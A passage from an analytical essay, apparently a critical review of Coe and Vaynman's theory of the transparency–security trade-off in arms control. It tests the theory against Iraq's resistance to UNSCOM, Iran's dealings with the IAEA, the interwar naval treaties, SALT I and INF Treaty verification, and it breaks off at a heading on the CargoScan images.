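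It is less certain that the CIA used inspections to help organise a coup. Coe and Vaynman say only that the agency "reportedly" used visits to coordinate with plotters. The June 1996 standoffs came as Iraqi security was breaking up a CIA-backed plot among army officers. Scott Ritter, a former UNSCOM inspector, later alleged that the CIA had used an inspection to support the plot. Even if Ritter was wrong, Saddam would have had reason to be alarmed by the timing.

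In December 1998, just after the inspectors left Iraq, American and British forces bombed the country for four days. They hit suspected weapons sites and also buildings belonging to the Special Republican Guard and the Special Security Organization. The military analyst William Arkin argued in the *Washington Post* the following month that the United States had learned much of what it knew about these organisations from UNSCOM's work. If he was right, the United States used knowledge from weapons inspections to attack the regime's guards, which is what an inspected state should fear in Coe and Vaynman's theory.

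### Bluffing Iran

A popular explanation after the invasion was that Saddam wanted his enemies, above all Iran, to think he still had forbidden weapons. If he had proved to the inspectors that the weapons were gone, Iran would have found out too. *Beware of Dog*, an essay that draws on the FBI's interrogations of Saddam, defends this view. Iraq had fought Iran from 1980 to 1988, and many Iraqi officials believed chemical weapons had saved their country.

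The wish to bluff would be the hardest motive for negotiators to deal with. They can design inspections that keep inspectors away from a president's bodyguards, but no inspection can verify that a state has disarmed while leaving its enemies unsure whether it has.

The captured records give little support to the explanation that Saddam was bluffing. Coe and Vaynman say that Koblentz found nothing to corroborate it and much that contradicts it. Pauly's chapter on Iraq, "Sanctions with Inspectors", finds no new evidence for it either. A planned bluff would probably have come up in Saddam's private meetings, but in 1998 he assured his own officials that Iraq had no hidden weapons left, "not even one screw". Iraq also kept telling the United Nations that it had disarmed, which would have undermined a bluff.

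There is some evidence, however. According to the FBI's record of a conversation in June 2004, Saddam said that he had kept inspectors out after 1998 mainly because of Iran, which worried him more than the American response did. He thought the inspectors would have shown the Iranians where an attack would do the most damage. He was a prisoner explaining himself to his captors, so his account is not very reliable. But if it is true, his motive was closer to the transparency–security trade-off than to a bluff.

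### The danger of owning up

*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) offers another explanation. Iraq had lied about its weapons and had to decide how much of the truth to admit. New admissions made the Security Council less likely to lift the sanctions, but continued denial also kept them in place.

The dilemma began within weeks of the ceasefire. In a lecture at Oxford, Braut-Hegghammer (2023) described how Iraq's weapons scientists advised the government to confess at once, since it could hardly hide programmes with thousands of employees. Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, overruled them. He decided that Iraq would declare only what it thought outsiders already knew, and ordered staff to hide the traces of everything else. Inspectors soon photographed trucks carrying nuclear equipment away from a base they were trying to inspect.

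Iraq then made matters worse by secretly destroying many weapons without UN inspectors present. It also got rid of records that could have proved what it had destroyed. After his capture, Saddam admitted that the unsupervised destruction had been a mistake.

In August 1995 Hussein Kamel fled to Jordan and began talking to UN inspectors and American intelligence. Saddam's government hurried to admit whatever Kamel might reveal. Officials packed boxes with documents, microfiches and computer disks, locked them in a henhouse on Kamel's chicken farm and hinted that the inspectors should look there. The episode convinced Western governments that Iraq was very good at deception, but the CIA concluded after the war that it had been a genuine attempt to come clean while saving face.

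An invented example shows how a truthful confession can increase suspicion. Suppose an observer initially puts the chance that Iraq has hidden weapons at 80%, and believes that inspectors would find such weapons three times out of four. The inspectors find nothing, so the estimate falls to 50%. Iraq then hands over files showing that it had hidden a large programme from the same inspectors. The observer decides that they would find hidden weapons only one time in four, which raises the estimate to 75%. Handing over the files counts only slightly in Iraq's favour, since a state with more to hide might also have done so. If such a state would do so 80% of the time, and an innocent one always, the estimate falls to about 71%, which is still higher than the 50% before Iraq confessed.

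Saddam also had trouble making his officials obey. When he finally decided to give the inspectors everything, Braut-Hegghammer says, ministers spent hours pleading with their staff to believe that the order was real. Some employees still hid valuable documents, including centrifuge designs, in their gardens, either because they hoped to sell them or because they were waiting for the regime to fall. Saddam's senior officials did not believe him when he told them that Iraq had no weapons.

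Pauly accepts much of this account but thinks it blames Iraqi mismanagement too much. In his view, the states pressuring Iraq never convinced it that they would reward compliance. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said in 1997 that she disagreed with governments that wanted to lift sanctions once Iraq had met its weapons obligations. Saddam told his advisers that they could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". On this view, Iraq might have refused even inspections that carried no risk, because it expected nothing in return.

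### Telling the explanations apart

If Koblentz is right, we would expect Iraq to have guarded some kinds of sites regardless of what inspectors already knew. If Braut-Hegghammer is right, we would instead expect it to have guarded facts about its past and admitted them once they were no longer secret.

| | Protecting Saddam | Bluffing Iran | Fear of owning up |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials should say in private | inspections will help a coup or an air strike | Iran must not learn that the weapons are gone | new admissions will bring new demands |
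| What Iraq should withhold | access to palaces and security offices | proof of disarmament | records of past weapons work |
| What it should do once a secret is out | keep guarding the sites | find a way to keep Iran guessing | admit the secret |

Kamel's defection is a useful test because it suddenly revealed to the inspectors much of what Iraq had been hiding. Iraq then released records of past weapons work, as Braut-Hegghammer's account would predict. A government trying to keep Iran guessing would probably not have handed over so much. But early the next year Iraq was again blocking visits to sites belonging to the security services, which fits Koblentz's account. Iraq seems to have withheld different things for different reasons. Fear of admitting past weapons work best explains the false declarations and missing records of 1991–95, while fear for Saddam's safety best explains the blocked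 visits of 1996–98.

Iraq's decision to stop cooperating altogether in August 1998 is harder to explain. The American campaign to remove Saddam made inspectors more dangerous to him and sanctions relief less likely. Koblentz's account and Pauly's therefore both predict that he would resist more as the campaign intensified. The recordings contain complaints about both problems, so they do not show which mattered more.

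### What Washington made of the resistance

The formal model assumes that both sides know how severe the trade-off is, but the US government largely missed Saddam's fear that inspections would threaten his security, even though the facts behind it were publicly known. The Washington Institute wrote at the time that Saddam wanted to keep UNSCOM from learning how his security services worked. Some American intelligence analysts also suggested that he was worried about his regime's safety.

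Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's former deputy head, told the US government's Washington File (2002) that protecting the weapons programmes was the Iraqi security organisations' highest priority after protecting the president. In late 2002 most people took this as a sign of hidden weapons, though it could also explain why an Iraq without hidden weapons might turn inspectors away. According to the Foreign Service Journal (2010), American analysts came to assume that Iraq always deceived inspectors, and did so because it had weapons to hide.

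The assumption that Iraq refused inspections because it was hiding weapons was reasonable in 1991 but wrong by 2002. Iraq might also have refused in order to protect Saddam, so American analysts should have treated refusals as weaker evidence of weapons than they did. But Iraq had badly fooled them before by concealing most of its biological weapons programme for four years, and they would have been wrong to trust innocent explanations then.

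### Would full inspections have prevented the war?

Coe and Vaynman claim that if inspections had posed no danger to Saddam's regime, Iraq would have accepted even the most thorough ones, Washington could have satisfied itself that the weapons were gone, and there would have been no war. This assumes that Iraq would have cooperated fully, that the inspectors would have reached a convincing answer, and that Washington would have accepted it. Even if each step had a 70% chance of following from the one before, the chance of all three would be only about one in three.

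Braut-Hegghammer and Pauly both identify reasons for Iraq's failure to cooperate that have nothing to do with Saddam's safety. Saddam also hoped to rearm one day. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, found that he had sought an end to sanctions while preserving his ability to rebuild the weapons programmes. Inspections would therefore have had to continue long after sanctions were lifted.

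It is also doubtful that inspectors could have proved that Iraq had disarmed. Coe and Vaynman point out that the Iraq Survey Group settled the question at modest cost, despite an insurgency. But it did so after Saddam had fallen, when it could question officials in custody and read captured files. Inspectors working in a country he still ruled would have interviewed frightened scientists and asked for records that Iraq had destroyed. They probably could have ruled out large factories but could not have ruled out a few hidden shells or a file in someone's garden.

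The last step depends on why the United States went to war, which scholars dispute. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides them into two schools. One holds that the Bush administration mainly wanted to remove a threat from Iraq's weapons and its supposed links to terrorists. The other holds that it wanted to preserve and extend American dominance, including by spreading liberal democracy. A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva takes the first view, arguing that Washington invaded mainly to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons. If this is right, convincing inspections might have prevented the war, but if the aim was to replace Saddam, they would only have removed the best public argument for invading.

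The events of 2002–03 are close to a test of the claim. Facing an invasion, Saddam readmitted inspectors in November 2002. They soon entered his palaces and carried out more than 700 inspections in under four months. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The invasion began less than two weeks later. Pauly concludes that Saddam could have done nothing to avoid it, and quotes Bush saying privately that month that "if Saddam Hussein leaves, we'll go in anyway".

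Coe and Vaynman could answer that by then it was too late. Had inspectors been free to go anywhere throughout the 1990s, Americans might never have become so sure that Iraq was hiding weapons, and the administration would have had a weaker case for war after the September 2001 attacks. This is plausible, but the United States would also have had to lift sanctions on Iraq, which no American government of the period was willing to do while Saddam ruled. The trade-off probably made the war more likely by prolonging the suspicion, but the evidence does not show that removing the trade-off would have been enough to prevent the war.

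### Why the 2015 deal mostly left Iran's military bases alone

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. It would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, far below the level used in weapons, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. The IAEA monitored the enrichment plants closely, and also monitored uranium ore supplies and centrifuge production.

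Under the deal, inspectors did not routinely monitor Iran's military bases. They could ask to visit a suspicious one, but a dispute over access could last up to 24 days, and Iranian officials said publicly that they would not allow such visits. Critics called this a serious gap because designing a bomb involves tests with conventional explosives, which Iran had reportedly carried out on military bases.

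Coe and Vaynman use their theory to explain why Iran accepted monitoring of its centrifuge plants but resisted full access to its military bases. Inspectors in a centrifuge plant would learn little about Iran's other defences, whereas inspectors on a base might collect targets for a future war. Requiring full access to the bases might have prevented a deal, and the monitoring Iran did accept could still be enough.

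Close monitoring of the uranium reduced how much inspectors needed to see elsewhere, as with a ban on producing fissile material. Coe and Vaynman devote only a paragraph to Iran and cite no Iranian records, so it is hard to know how much Iran's fear of exposure affected the terms. Iran may also have wanted to hide old violations, much as Iraq did. In December 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort to develop a nuclear weapon before the end of 2003. The agency suspected that explosives tests had taken place at the Parchin military complex, where Iranians collected the samples themselves under agency supervision.

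The deal's safer inspections still carried some risk to Iran. Coe and Vaynman cite Austin Long's April 2015 *Washington Post* article on this danger, "If You Really Want to Bomb Iran, Take the Deal".

The United States left the deal in May 2018, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was complying. Iran began to exceed the limits the following year, and in February 2021 it withdrew the extra access that the deal had given inspectors. A law passed by Iran's parliament had required this step unless sanctions were lifted, which looks more like bargaining than fear of exposure. But parliament passed the law days after the assassination of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a leading nuclear scientist, so Iranian politicians were also thinking about security.

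### After the strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's governing board found Iran in breach of its duty to account for its nuclear material. Israel attacked the next day, bombing nuclear and military sites and killing several nuclear scientists. On 22 June the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. A ceasefire followed two days later. In early July Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA and required its Supreme National Security Council to approve any inspection. The agency's remaining inspectors left the country.

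Iranian officials accused the IAEA of helping the attackers by passing confidential information to Israel, including the names of scientists. They cited documents that Iran claimed to have taken from Israel. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, denied that the agency had helped bring about the attack. Iran has not produced evidence that outsiders could confirm.

Israel and the United States could find the main targets without a leak. An Iranian opposition group had revealed the Natanz plant in 2002, and the American, British and French leaders had revealed Fordow in 2009. Israel also had other sources, including an archive of Iranian nuclear documents that its agents stole in 2018. Fereydoon Abbasi, one of the scientists killed, had been on a public UN sanctions list since 2007.

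The attackers did, however, have information that came from inspections. As part of its normal work, the IAEA regularly told its member states, including Israel and the United States, how many centrifuges Iran was running and how much uranium it had enriched. These reports would have helped military planners judge which sites mattered most, though how much the planners relied on them is not publicly known. The case for secret collusion is therefore much weaker than it was with UNSCOM, where American officials eventually acknowledged the spying. But even if Iran does not believe there was collusion, it can still conclude that inspectors' ordinary reports can help its enemies.

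The strikes made this problem worse, because inspectors now need to see more than they did before the war and Iran has more to lose by showing them. The IAEA estimated that when the attack began, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which could supply roughly ten bombs if enriched further. The agency needs to know where that uranium is, but if it finds out and tells its members, Israel and the United States will know where to bomb. An inspection of Fordow would also show them how much damage they had done and whether to attack again.

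Iran let inspectors return in late August to watch the refuelling of its nuclear power station at Bushehr. By mid-November they had made about a dozen visits to sites that the attacks had not damaged, but none to the bombed sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. This is roughly what we would expect from the transparency–security trade-off, but a government would also act this way if it wanted to win the largest concessions for its most valuable access.

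The diplomacy of those months suggests that Iran was partly acting on the second motive, bargaining. On 9 September Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections, and Iran warned that the arrangement would not survive the return of UN sanctions. Sanctions returned at the end of that month. On 20 November the IAEA's board demanded that Iran account for its uranium without delay, and Iran declared the Cairo arrangement over. Neither the sanctions nor the resolution changed how much an inspection of Fordow would reveal, so fear of exposure alone does not easily explain the timing of Iran's decision. If Iran opened the bombed sites in exchange for sanctions relief alone, that would suggest it had mainly been bargaining. If it held out for a guarantee against further attacks, or for limits on what the agency tells its members, fear of exposure would seem the better explanation.

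## Warships and missile launchers: limits that needed no inspectors

States that cannot safely admit inspectors can still limit weapons they can watch from outside. Coe and Vaynman therefore predict that where inspections would reveal too much, agreements will cover only such weapons. Their main evidence is the interwar naval treaties and the first SALT agreement of 1972. These agreements were closed, or nearly so. The parties sent no inspectors and relied on spies, newspapers and, later, satellites to catch cheating.

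### Counting battleships

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships and aircraft carriers of Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy. Britain and the United States could each have about five tons of battleships for every three Japan had. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns of more than 16 inches, and the five powers agreed, with a few exceptions, not to start building any for ten years. EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* describes how a second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the limits to the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of the three largest navies.

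Battleships took years to build, usually in the open. In 1921 a British official expected the Admiralty, which ran the navy, to hear soon "from one source or another" if a rival began building a battleship or a submarine. The French remarked at the Washington conference that it was hard to lay a keel without the world knowing. In 1932 the Admiralty called inspection of ship numbers and gun sizes "clearly unnecessary". The ten-year halt in battleship building also made checking simpler, because a new keel would usually be a violation whatever the ship weighed.

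The Washington naval treaty required each power to tell the others when it laid down a replacement battleship, and to give the ship's dimensions and tonnage. These declarations needed each state's cooperation, so Coe and Vaynman are not quite right that the naval treaties had no provision for cooperative monitoring. However, such declarations reveal much less than a visit to the shipyard.

### Weighing them

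Spies were much worse at judging the weight of ships than at counting them. The treaties measured a ship by its standard displacement, which is its weight when fully equipped for war but without fuel or reserve boiler water, according to the naval history site Naval Gazing (2018). No ship was ever in that condition, so an observer could only estimate the figure.

Several governments cheated on the tonnage limits. Naval Gazing describes the cheating as extensive and calls Japan's Mogami-class cruisers probably the worst breach. Japan declared them at 8,500 tons each, but they weighed about 11,000. Because the London treaty capped the total weight of Japan's cruisers, understating the weight of each one let Japan build more of them. A British naval constructor who saw the declared figures reportedly said that the Japanese must be either lying or building flimsy ships.

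In 1934 Italy laid down two battleships that it declared at 35,000 tons but that displaced about 41,000 when built. Its cruiser Gorizia was also well over the limit. British dockyard staff could see this in 1936, when an explosion forced her into Gibraltar for repairs and gave them something close to an inspection.

Naval intelligence was more useful for negotiating limits than for verifying them. Munson, in *ONI and the Washington Naval Conference of 1921-1922*, credits the US Office of Naval Intelligence with helping American negotiators achieve their aims. British codebreakers read much of Japan's diplomatic traffic around the time of the London conference, but telegrams about bargaining positions did not show how much a ship weighed.

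Coe and Vaynman accept that espionage could miss small excesses of tonnage, but cite the Admiralty's view that it would readily detect large ones. Italy's battleships were each 6,000 tons over the limit, enough that ten of them would weigh nearly as much as twelve legal ones. Still, an overweight battleship is much less dangerous than a secret one, which no party managed to build. Espionage was good enough to enforce the limits on the number of ships, but it did not enforce the limits on their weight.

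Japan hid even more after the treaties lapsed at the end of 1936. It built the battleship Yamato behind screens of matting. American and British intelligence knew that Japan was building large battleships but badly underestimated their size and did not realise they would carry 18-inch guns. The Admiralty had been too confident in 1932 when it said there could be "no real doubt" about the size of guns.

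One clause of the Washington treaty does not fit the prediction. Britain, the United States and Japan promised not to build new fortifications or naval bases on many of their Pacific islands. They accepted this limit without inspectors too, even though a gun battery on a remote island is much harder to see than a battleship in a shipyard.

### Why armies and aircraft were different

The Washington conference limited aircraft carriers but not aircraft. According to Coe and Vaynman, the Americans ruled out direct limits on military aircraft because nobody could verify where the civilian aircraft industry ended and military use began. The British also noted the "narrow line" between commercial and military aviation. Carriers and aircraft are the most useful comparison in the interwar case because the same governments negotiated over both in the same months, under the same financial pressure.

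Inspectors might not have solved the problem. They could have confirmed that an airliner had no bomb racks, but they could not have stopped its owner from fitting some when war came. Armies posed a similar difficulty. British officials worried that conscription gave France an unlimited supply of skilled mechanics whom its air force could call up in an emergency, and that German planners would treat every man of military age as a potential soldier. The danger in both cases was that a state could mobilise quickly. This was no secret, and inspectors could not have slowed the mobilisation.

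Coe and Vaynman answer that inspection had already worked in Germany under the Treaty of Versailles, as even the French admitted. This is hard to reconcile with Vaynman's later work with Volpe, which describes Allied inspectors who often could not tell civilian from military machinery. Perhaps the inspectors kept Germany from fielding a large army but missed much in the factories. Germany had also been defeated and could not refuse them.

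In a footnote, Coe and Vaynman suggest that the powers could have avoided the problem by banning the manufacture of all mechanised vehicles, including civilian ones, because each side could then have watched for violations from outside. Such a ban would have meant giving up cars and tractors, which shows how much a limit might have to cover before outsiders could verify it.

The Washington conference dropped land armaments before anyone had to decide how to inspect them. Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922) reports that France mainly wanted to keep its military power over Germany, and that remarks by the French premier, Aristide Briand, took the subject off the agenda. A cable of November 1921 in Papers Past, an archive of New Zealand newspapers, described land armaments as "practically shelved" because too few of the countries concerned were present.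 Five governments could settle most of the world's naval rivalry among themselves, but they could not do the same for armies while Germany and Russia were absent.

### What British officials did not want inspectors to see

The stronger evidence for the transparency–security trade-off comes from the general disarmament conference that opened in Geneva in February 1932. France considered inspections essential to any limits on armies or air forces, because without them it could not be sure that Germany would remain weaker. Britain resisted. An Admiralty memorandum warned that inspectors might see Britain's stocks of war material, some of which had fallen to "a dangerously low level". The First Lord of the Admiralty, the minister responsible for the navy, spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain could accept these shortages only as long as other countries did not know about them.

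These were private papers, so the officials were not using security as an excuse for a foreign audience. The navy's experts warned about stocks in the same memorandum that called inspection unnecessary for counting ships, so they saw the danger only where inspectors would have been needed.

The danger they described differs somewhat from the one in Coe and Vaynman's formal model. In the Locarno Treaty of 1925, Britain had promised to help defend France if Germany attacked. British ministers feared that inspections would reveal Britain to be weaker than others believed, and so show France, a friendly country, that this promise was worth little. In the model, each side already knows how strong the other is. American officials feared something closer to the danger in the model, that inspection would teach the Japanese too much about the defences of the Philippines.

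Coe and Vaynman give British resistance to inspection too much weight when they say it "scuttled" the attempts at general disarmament. On 14 October 1933 the British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, presented a plan that included a system of international supervision. Germany, now under Hitler, announced that same day that it was leaving the conference. It objected to a plan that would have kept it weaker than its neighbours for several more years.

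### Cost, "offensive" weapons and politics

Cost largely explains why the Washington conference succeeded. *Five Arms Control Lessons* (Costlow, 2022) describes Japan's plan for eight battleships and eight armoured cruisers, all less than eight years old, and America's plan for a navy "second to none". Both countries were planning these fleets as a postwar slump began. Moderates in Japan feared that a naval race would burden the economy, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. The navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, also saw that limits would reduce the threat from the American fleet.

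Cost also explains part of the difference between ships and armies. The United States had a small army and an ocean on either side, so it could save the most money on warships and most needed its rivals to limit theirs. But cost does not explain why the conference limited carriers and not aircraft, or why the Geneva talks failed during the Great Depression, when governments had even more reason to save.

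Another possible explanation, that states tried to ban "offensive" weapons and leave "defensive" ones, seems unlikely. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, did demand an end to preparation for "offensive naval war" in his speech opening the Washington conference, which The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* quotes. But Coe and Vaynman found little sign in the conference transcripts or in British and American internal discussions that the distinction decided which weapons states limited. Governments did discuss it, but each tended to describe the weapons it relied on most as defensive, which would have made it hard to agree on which weapons were offensive.

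Politics best explains why the naval limits ended. Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and the limits lapsed two years later. Battleships were as easy to see in 1934 as in 1922, but Japan's government was no longer willing to accept a smaller fleet than those of Britain and the United States. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge in a footnote that political changes in Germany and Japan led both countries to abandon the treaties.

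### The freeze that failed in 1964

On 21 January 1964 President Johnson proposed that the superpowers freeze their strategic nuclear delivery vehicles, according to the State Department's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration* (2018). The freeze would have held missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels, and inspectors would have checked compliance.

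The Soviet Union was bound to dislike inspections of a freeze. In 1961 it had refused to let inspectors verify the weapons that each side would keep during disarmament, and under a freeze, where no weapons are destroyed, inspectors would see almost nothing else. In March 1964, discussing a separate American offer to open some nuclear plants to inspection, the Soviet ambassador described his country's traditional policy as "no inspection without actual disarmament", according to *Arms Control and Disarmament*, a State Department collection of documents from the Johnson years. According to an American paper of 1963, Moscow's main fear was military, since inspectors might find new targets, but it also disliked having an outside authority on its soil.

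American officials also had secrets to protect. In June 1964 a committee of senior officials discussed which missile parts the freeze should control. The State Department's *Summary of Actions* records that they left out guidance systems and the re-entry vehicles that carry warheads back through the atmosphere. Coe and Vaynman cite a document from the same year in which officials warned that inspecting re-entry vehicles could disclose sensitive details of American warheads.

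The committee also worried about exposing American intelligence sources. If the United States had to justify each inspection by explaining what it had already seen, it would reveal how much its intelligence could detect. The CIA's *Dear Bill* (1964), a letter to the head of the US arms control agency, welcomed a change to the plan under which inspectors would not have to give such reasons. It also asked for enough inspections of undeclared sites to protect the agency's secrets, an unusual case in which more inspection would have made the inspecting side safer.

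Coe and Vaynman conclude that the trade-off was too severe for either side. They cite an American official who later said that inspection was no more acceptable to the Americans than to the Russians. Yet the committee approved the verification plan in June, subject to changes. Its members may have thought the plan safe once they had left out the most sensitive parts, or expected Moscow to refuse it. The documents support the more limited conclusion that fear of exposure had already shaped what Washington would propose.

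### From missiles to launchers

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT I in May 1972. Its agreement on offensive weapons froze the number of long-range missile launchers on land and in submarines for five years. Each side would check the other's compliance using its own satellites and other means.

Coe and Vaynman credit the change to satellites, but their chronology is wrong. In their appendix, they date SALT I to 1979, the year of SALT II, and say that American spy satellites went into orbit in the fifteen years after the freeze proposal. SALT I came eight years after the proposal, and the first successful satellites had flown in 1960. The CIA's *Meeting on Disclosure of U.S. Satellite Reconnaissance Program and Capabilities* (1964) dates from June of that year, when the committee was discussing how to verify the freeze.

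A better version of their argument is that satellites improved and officials came to rely on them. According to a May 1964 note attached to the CIA's letter, the agency's director still refused to accept that unilateral monitoring would be adequate. In March 1967 Johnson told an audience in Nashville that he knew from space photography how many missiles the enemy had. In 1971 the United States began launching Hexagon satellites, which could photograph huge areas in fine detail. It dropped its demand for inspectors during the SALT negotiations. Better pictures probably made this possible, although the CIA had also changed directors and Washington may have become willing to accept more doubt.

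The negotiators limited launchers because satellites could count them. A missile silo is a large concrete shaft that takes many months to build and cannot move. Missiles are made in factories and can be stored in warehouses, where satellites cannot see them. The 1964 proposal had focused on missiles, which is partly why it needed inspectors at production sites. By limiting silos and submarines instead, the negotiators avoided the need for factory inspections.

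Satellites could not see how many warheads a missile carried, and SALT I left both sides free to add more. The agreement also restricted how much a silo could be enlarged, to keep the Soviet Union from replacing its smaller missiles with much bigger ones. Soviet engineers then designed the SS-19, a considerably larger missile that fitted within the restrictions. Under the naval treaties, too, states had kept to the limits that rivals could see while building up strength in less visible ways.

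SALT I did require a little cooperation. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and not to conceal its weapons deliberately. Coe and Vaynman count leaving activities unconcealed as one way a state can open itself to monitoring, so by their definition this was not a purely closed deal either. But the promise exposed only what satellites could already see.

### Soviet inferiority in 1964

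Both satellites and the missile balance changed between 1964 and 1972. In 1964 the United States had several times as many intercontinental missiles as the Soviet Union, and Coe and Vaynman note that a freeze would have left Moscow at a disadvantage. Moscow therefore had good reason to reject the freeze even if inspections had revealed nothing. In 1972, SALT I froze land-based launchers at a higher number for the Soviet Union (1,618) than for the United States (1,054).

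A state that is behind may still accept limits. Japan accepted a smaller fleet in 1922 because it expected to fall further behind if the race went on. The Soviet Union in 1964 expected to catch up, and did. The freeze that the United States proposed would have prevented this and offered the Soviet Union nothing in return.

The two explanations also overlap. A state with only a couple of hundred missiles has more to fear from inspectors who note the missiles' exact positions, because an enemy might hope to destroy them all at once. By 1972 the Soviet Union had too many missiles for that, and American satellites had photographed the silos anyway.

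The military balance and satellite surveillance changed over the same period, so comparing the two negotiations cannot show which change persuaded the Soviet Union to agree. The American shift is easier to explain. Soviet inferiority gave the United States no reason to demand inspectors in 1964, and parity gave it no reason to drop that demand later, but greater confidence in satellites did. Most likely, satellites made the deal acceptable to the Americans and parity made it acceptable to the Soviets.

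### Why nobody sent inspectors to see the rest

The fact that states limited visible weapons is only weak evidence for the trade-off. A government that feared cheating but not inspectors would also have started with battleships and silos, because they are the easiest weapons to check. It would then have used inspectors to extend the limits to what it could not see from outside, such as the true weight of a cruiser or the number of warheads on a missile.

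States did not take that step in any of these agreements, and the trade-off partly explains why, better than cost, hostility or the wish to catch up. Inspectors are cheap compared with battleships, so cost cannot explain it. Hostility and the wish to catch up explain why Germany and the Soviet Union rejected particular limits, but not why the Admiralty worried about foreigners seeing its storerooms, or why American officials worried about their own warheads while drafting a plan to inspect Soviet missiles. The British and American governments both wanted to know what their rivals were building, but each had its own reasons to keep inspectors away from some of its secrets.

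## The INF Treaty: safer inspections or changed politics

In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty, which banned their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They also agreed to admit each other's inspectors, which the naval powers and the SALT negotiators had avoided. The Soviet Union had refused inspections on its own territory for most of the Cold War, so its change of mind may help explain what makes inspections acceptable. New procedures may have made inspections safer, or the danger may have been much the same and Mikhail Gorbachev's government may have judged it differently.

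Coe and Vaynman use both explanations. In their account, Washington came to see the transparency–security trade-off as mild because of safer procedures, while Moscow came to the same view mainly because it revised its estimate of the danger.

### Missiles that satellites could not count

The most important Soviet missile in the talks, the SS-20, had a range of about 5,000 kilometres and carried three nuclear warheads, according to Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*. A large vehicle carried and launched it, so satellites could not count it as reliably as the silos that SALT I had limited. In June 1987 Kenneth Adelman, the head of the US arms control agency, explained that crews could move mobile launchers often and at night, and hide them far more easily. If a satellite photographed a launcher in one forest on Monday and in another on Thursday, analysts might not know whether they had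 seen one launcher or two.

The Soviet Union declared 826 intermediate-range missiles as of November 1987. Of these, 356 were away from their launchers and operating bases, in places such as depots, repair shops and factories.

A complete ban made checking easier in one respect. The Los Angeles Times (1989) pointed out that finding even one banned missile after mid-1991 would prove a violation, whereas checking a numerical limit would require counting every missile. But a ban did not help satellites see inside a shed or a factory.

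### "Anytime, anywhere"

The United States first asked for "anytime, anywhere" inspections, which would have given inspectors access to nearly any site connected with missiles. It had sometimes proposed inspections that it expected the Soviet Union to refuse. By 1987 the Soviet Union seemed likely to accept, and American officials had to consider what Soviet inspectors might learn about U.S. stealth technology, advanced radar and military manufacturing.

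Jack Mendelson, a supporter of arms control, wrote that year that the administration had been slow to notice the proposal's "very unpleasant side effects". Some officials nicknamed the proposal "Fruit Loops", because Soviet inspectors could in theory have demanded to see the factory that made the breakfast cereal. The CIA wanted to drop all on-site inspections. In 1988 William Burns, who had succeeded Adelman, told Congress that inspections of this kind would have put American security at unnecessary risk.

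Maynard Glitman, the chief American negotiator, wrote in his 2006 memoir that the United States had to accept whatever monitoring it demanded of the Soviet Union, and that at times this "began to look like a very expensive trade off". The closer negotiators came to certainty about Soviet behaviour, the more they endangered American secrets unrelated to the treaty. Glitman saw that the talks could fail for lack of inspections that were both strict enough to catch cheating and safe enough for American defences. This is what Coe and Vaynman mean by a severe trade-off. Glitman wrote almost twenty years later, but the press reports of 1987 and Burns's testimony confirm that officials had these worries at the time.

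The worries explain why Washington withdrew its proposal. They are weaker evidence for Coe and Vaynman's claim that a severe trade-off blocked agreement in the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, because the contemporary sources they cite for the American worries date from 1987 and 1988. They also cite two Soviet participants, who recalled that Moscow thought early inspection proposals were meant to "discover the strengths, weaknesses, and vital characteristics of Soviet weapons". But the Soviet delegation walked out in the autumn of 1983, around the time the first American Pershing II missiles reached West Germany. Those missiles are more likely than inspections to have ended the first round.

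### A difference of twenty centimetres

The hardest technical problem was at Votkinsk, where the Soviet Union had assembled the SS-20 and still assembled the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed. According to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of an official history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, the two missiles' first stages looked the same, their canisters were similar in size and weight, and both missiles left the plant in similar railcars. The SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07 metres. American inspectors had to detect that difference inside a sealed canister inside a railcar. Otherwise, the Soviet Union could have shipped an SS-20 in an SS-25's canister.

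The treaty relied on portal monitoring, which kept inspectors outside the plant, because opening every canister would have exposed the SS-25. Inspectors patrolled the perimeter and could measure and weigh any departing railcar big enough to hold a banned missile. Eight times a year, they could also have the cap removed from a canister of their choice and look inside.

Suppose fifty canisters left the plant each year. Inspectors who opened eight at random would have a 16% chance of finding a single disguised SS-20, about a 60% chance of finding at least one of five, and an 86% chance of finding at least one of ten. Those odds might deter a government from secretly rebuilding a missile force, but not from slipping out one or two missiles. To catch so few, inspectors needed a way to check every canister without opening it.

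In late 1983 the Pentagon had already asked Sandia National Laboratory, which designs parts of nuclear weapons, for ways to monitor factory gates. By 1986 Sandia was studying specific designs, and it built a full-scale site to test them. This work led to CargoScan, an X-ray machine at Votkinsk large enough for a railcar. A cable would pull the car past the X-ray source, and inspectors would use the image to check the dimensions of the missile's second stage. The two governments had to agree on how much of the missile the image could show, because CargoScan had no information barrier to limit the result to whether the missile was banned.

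### The quarrel over the images

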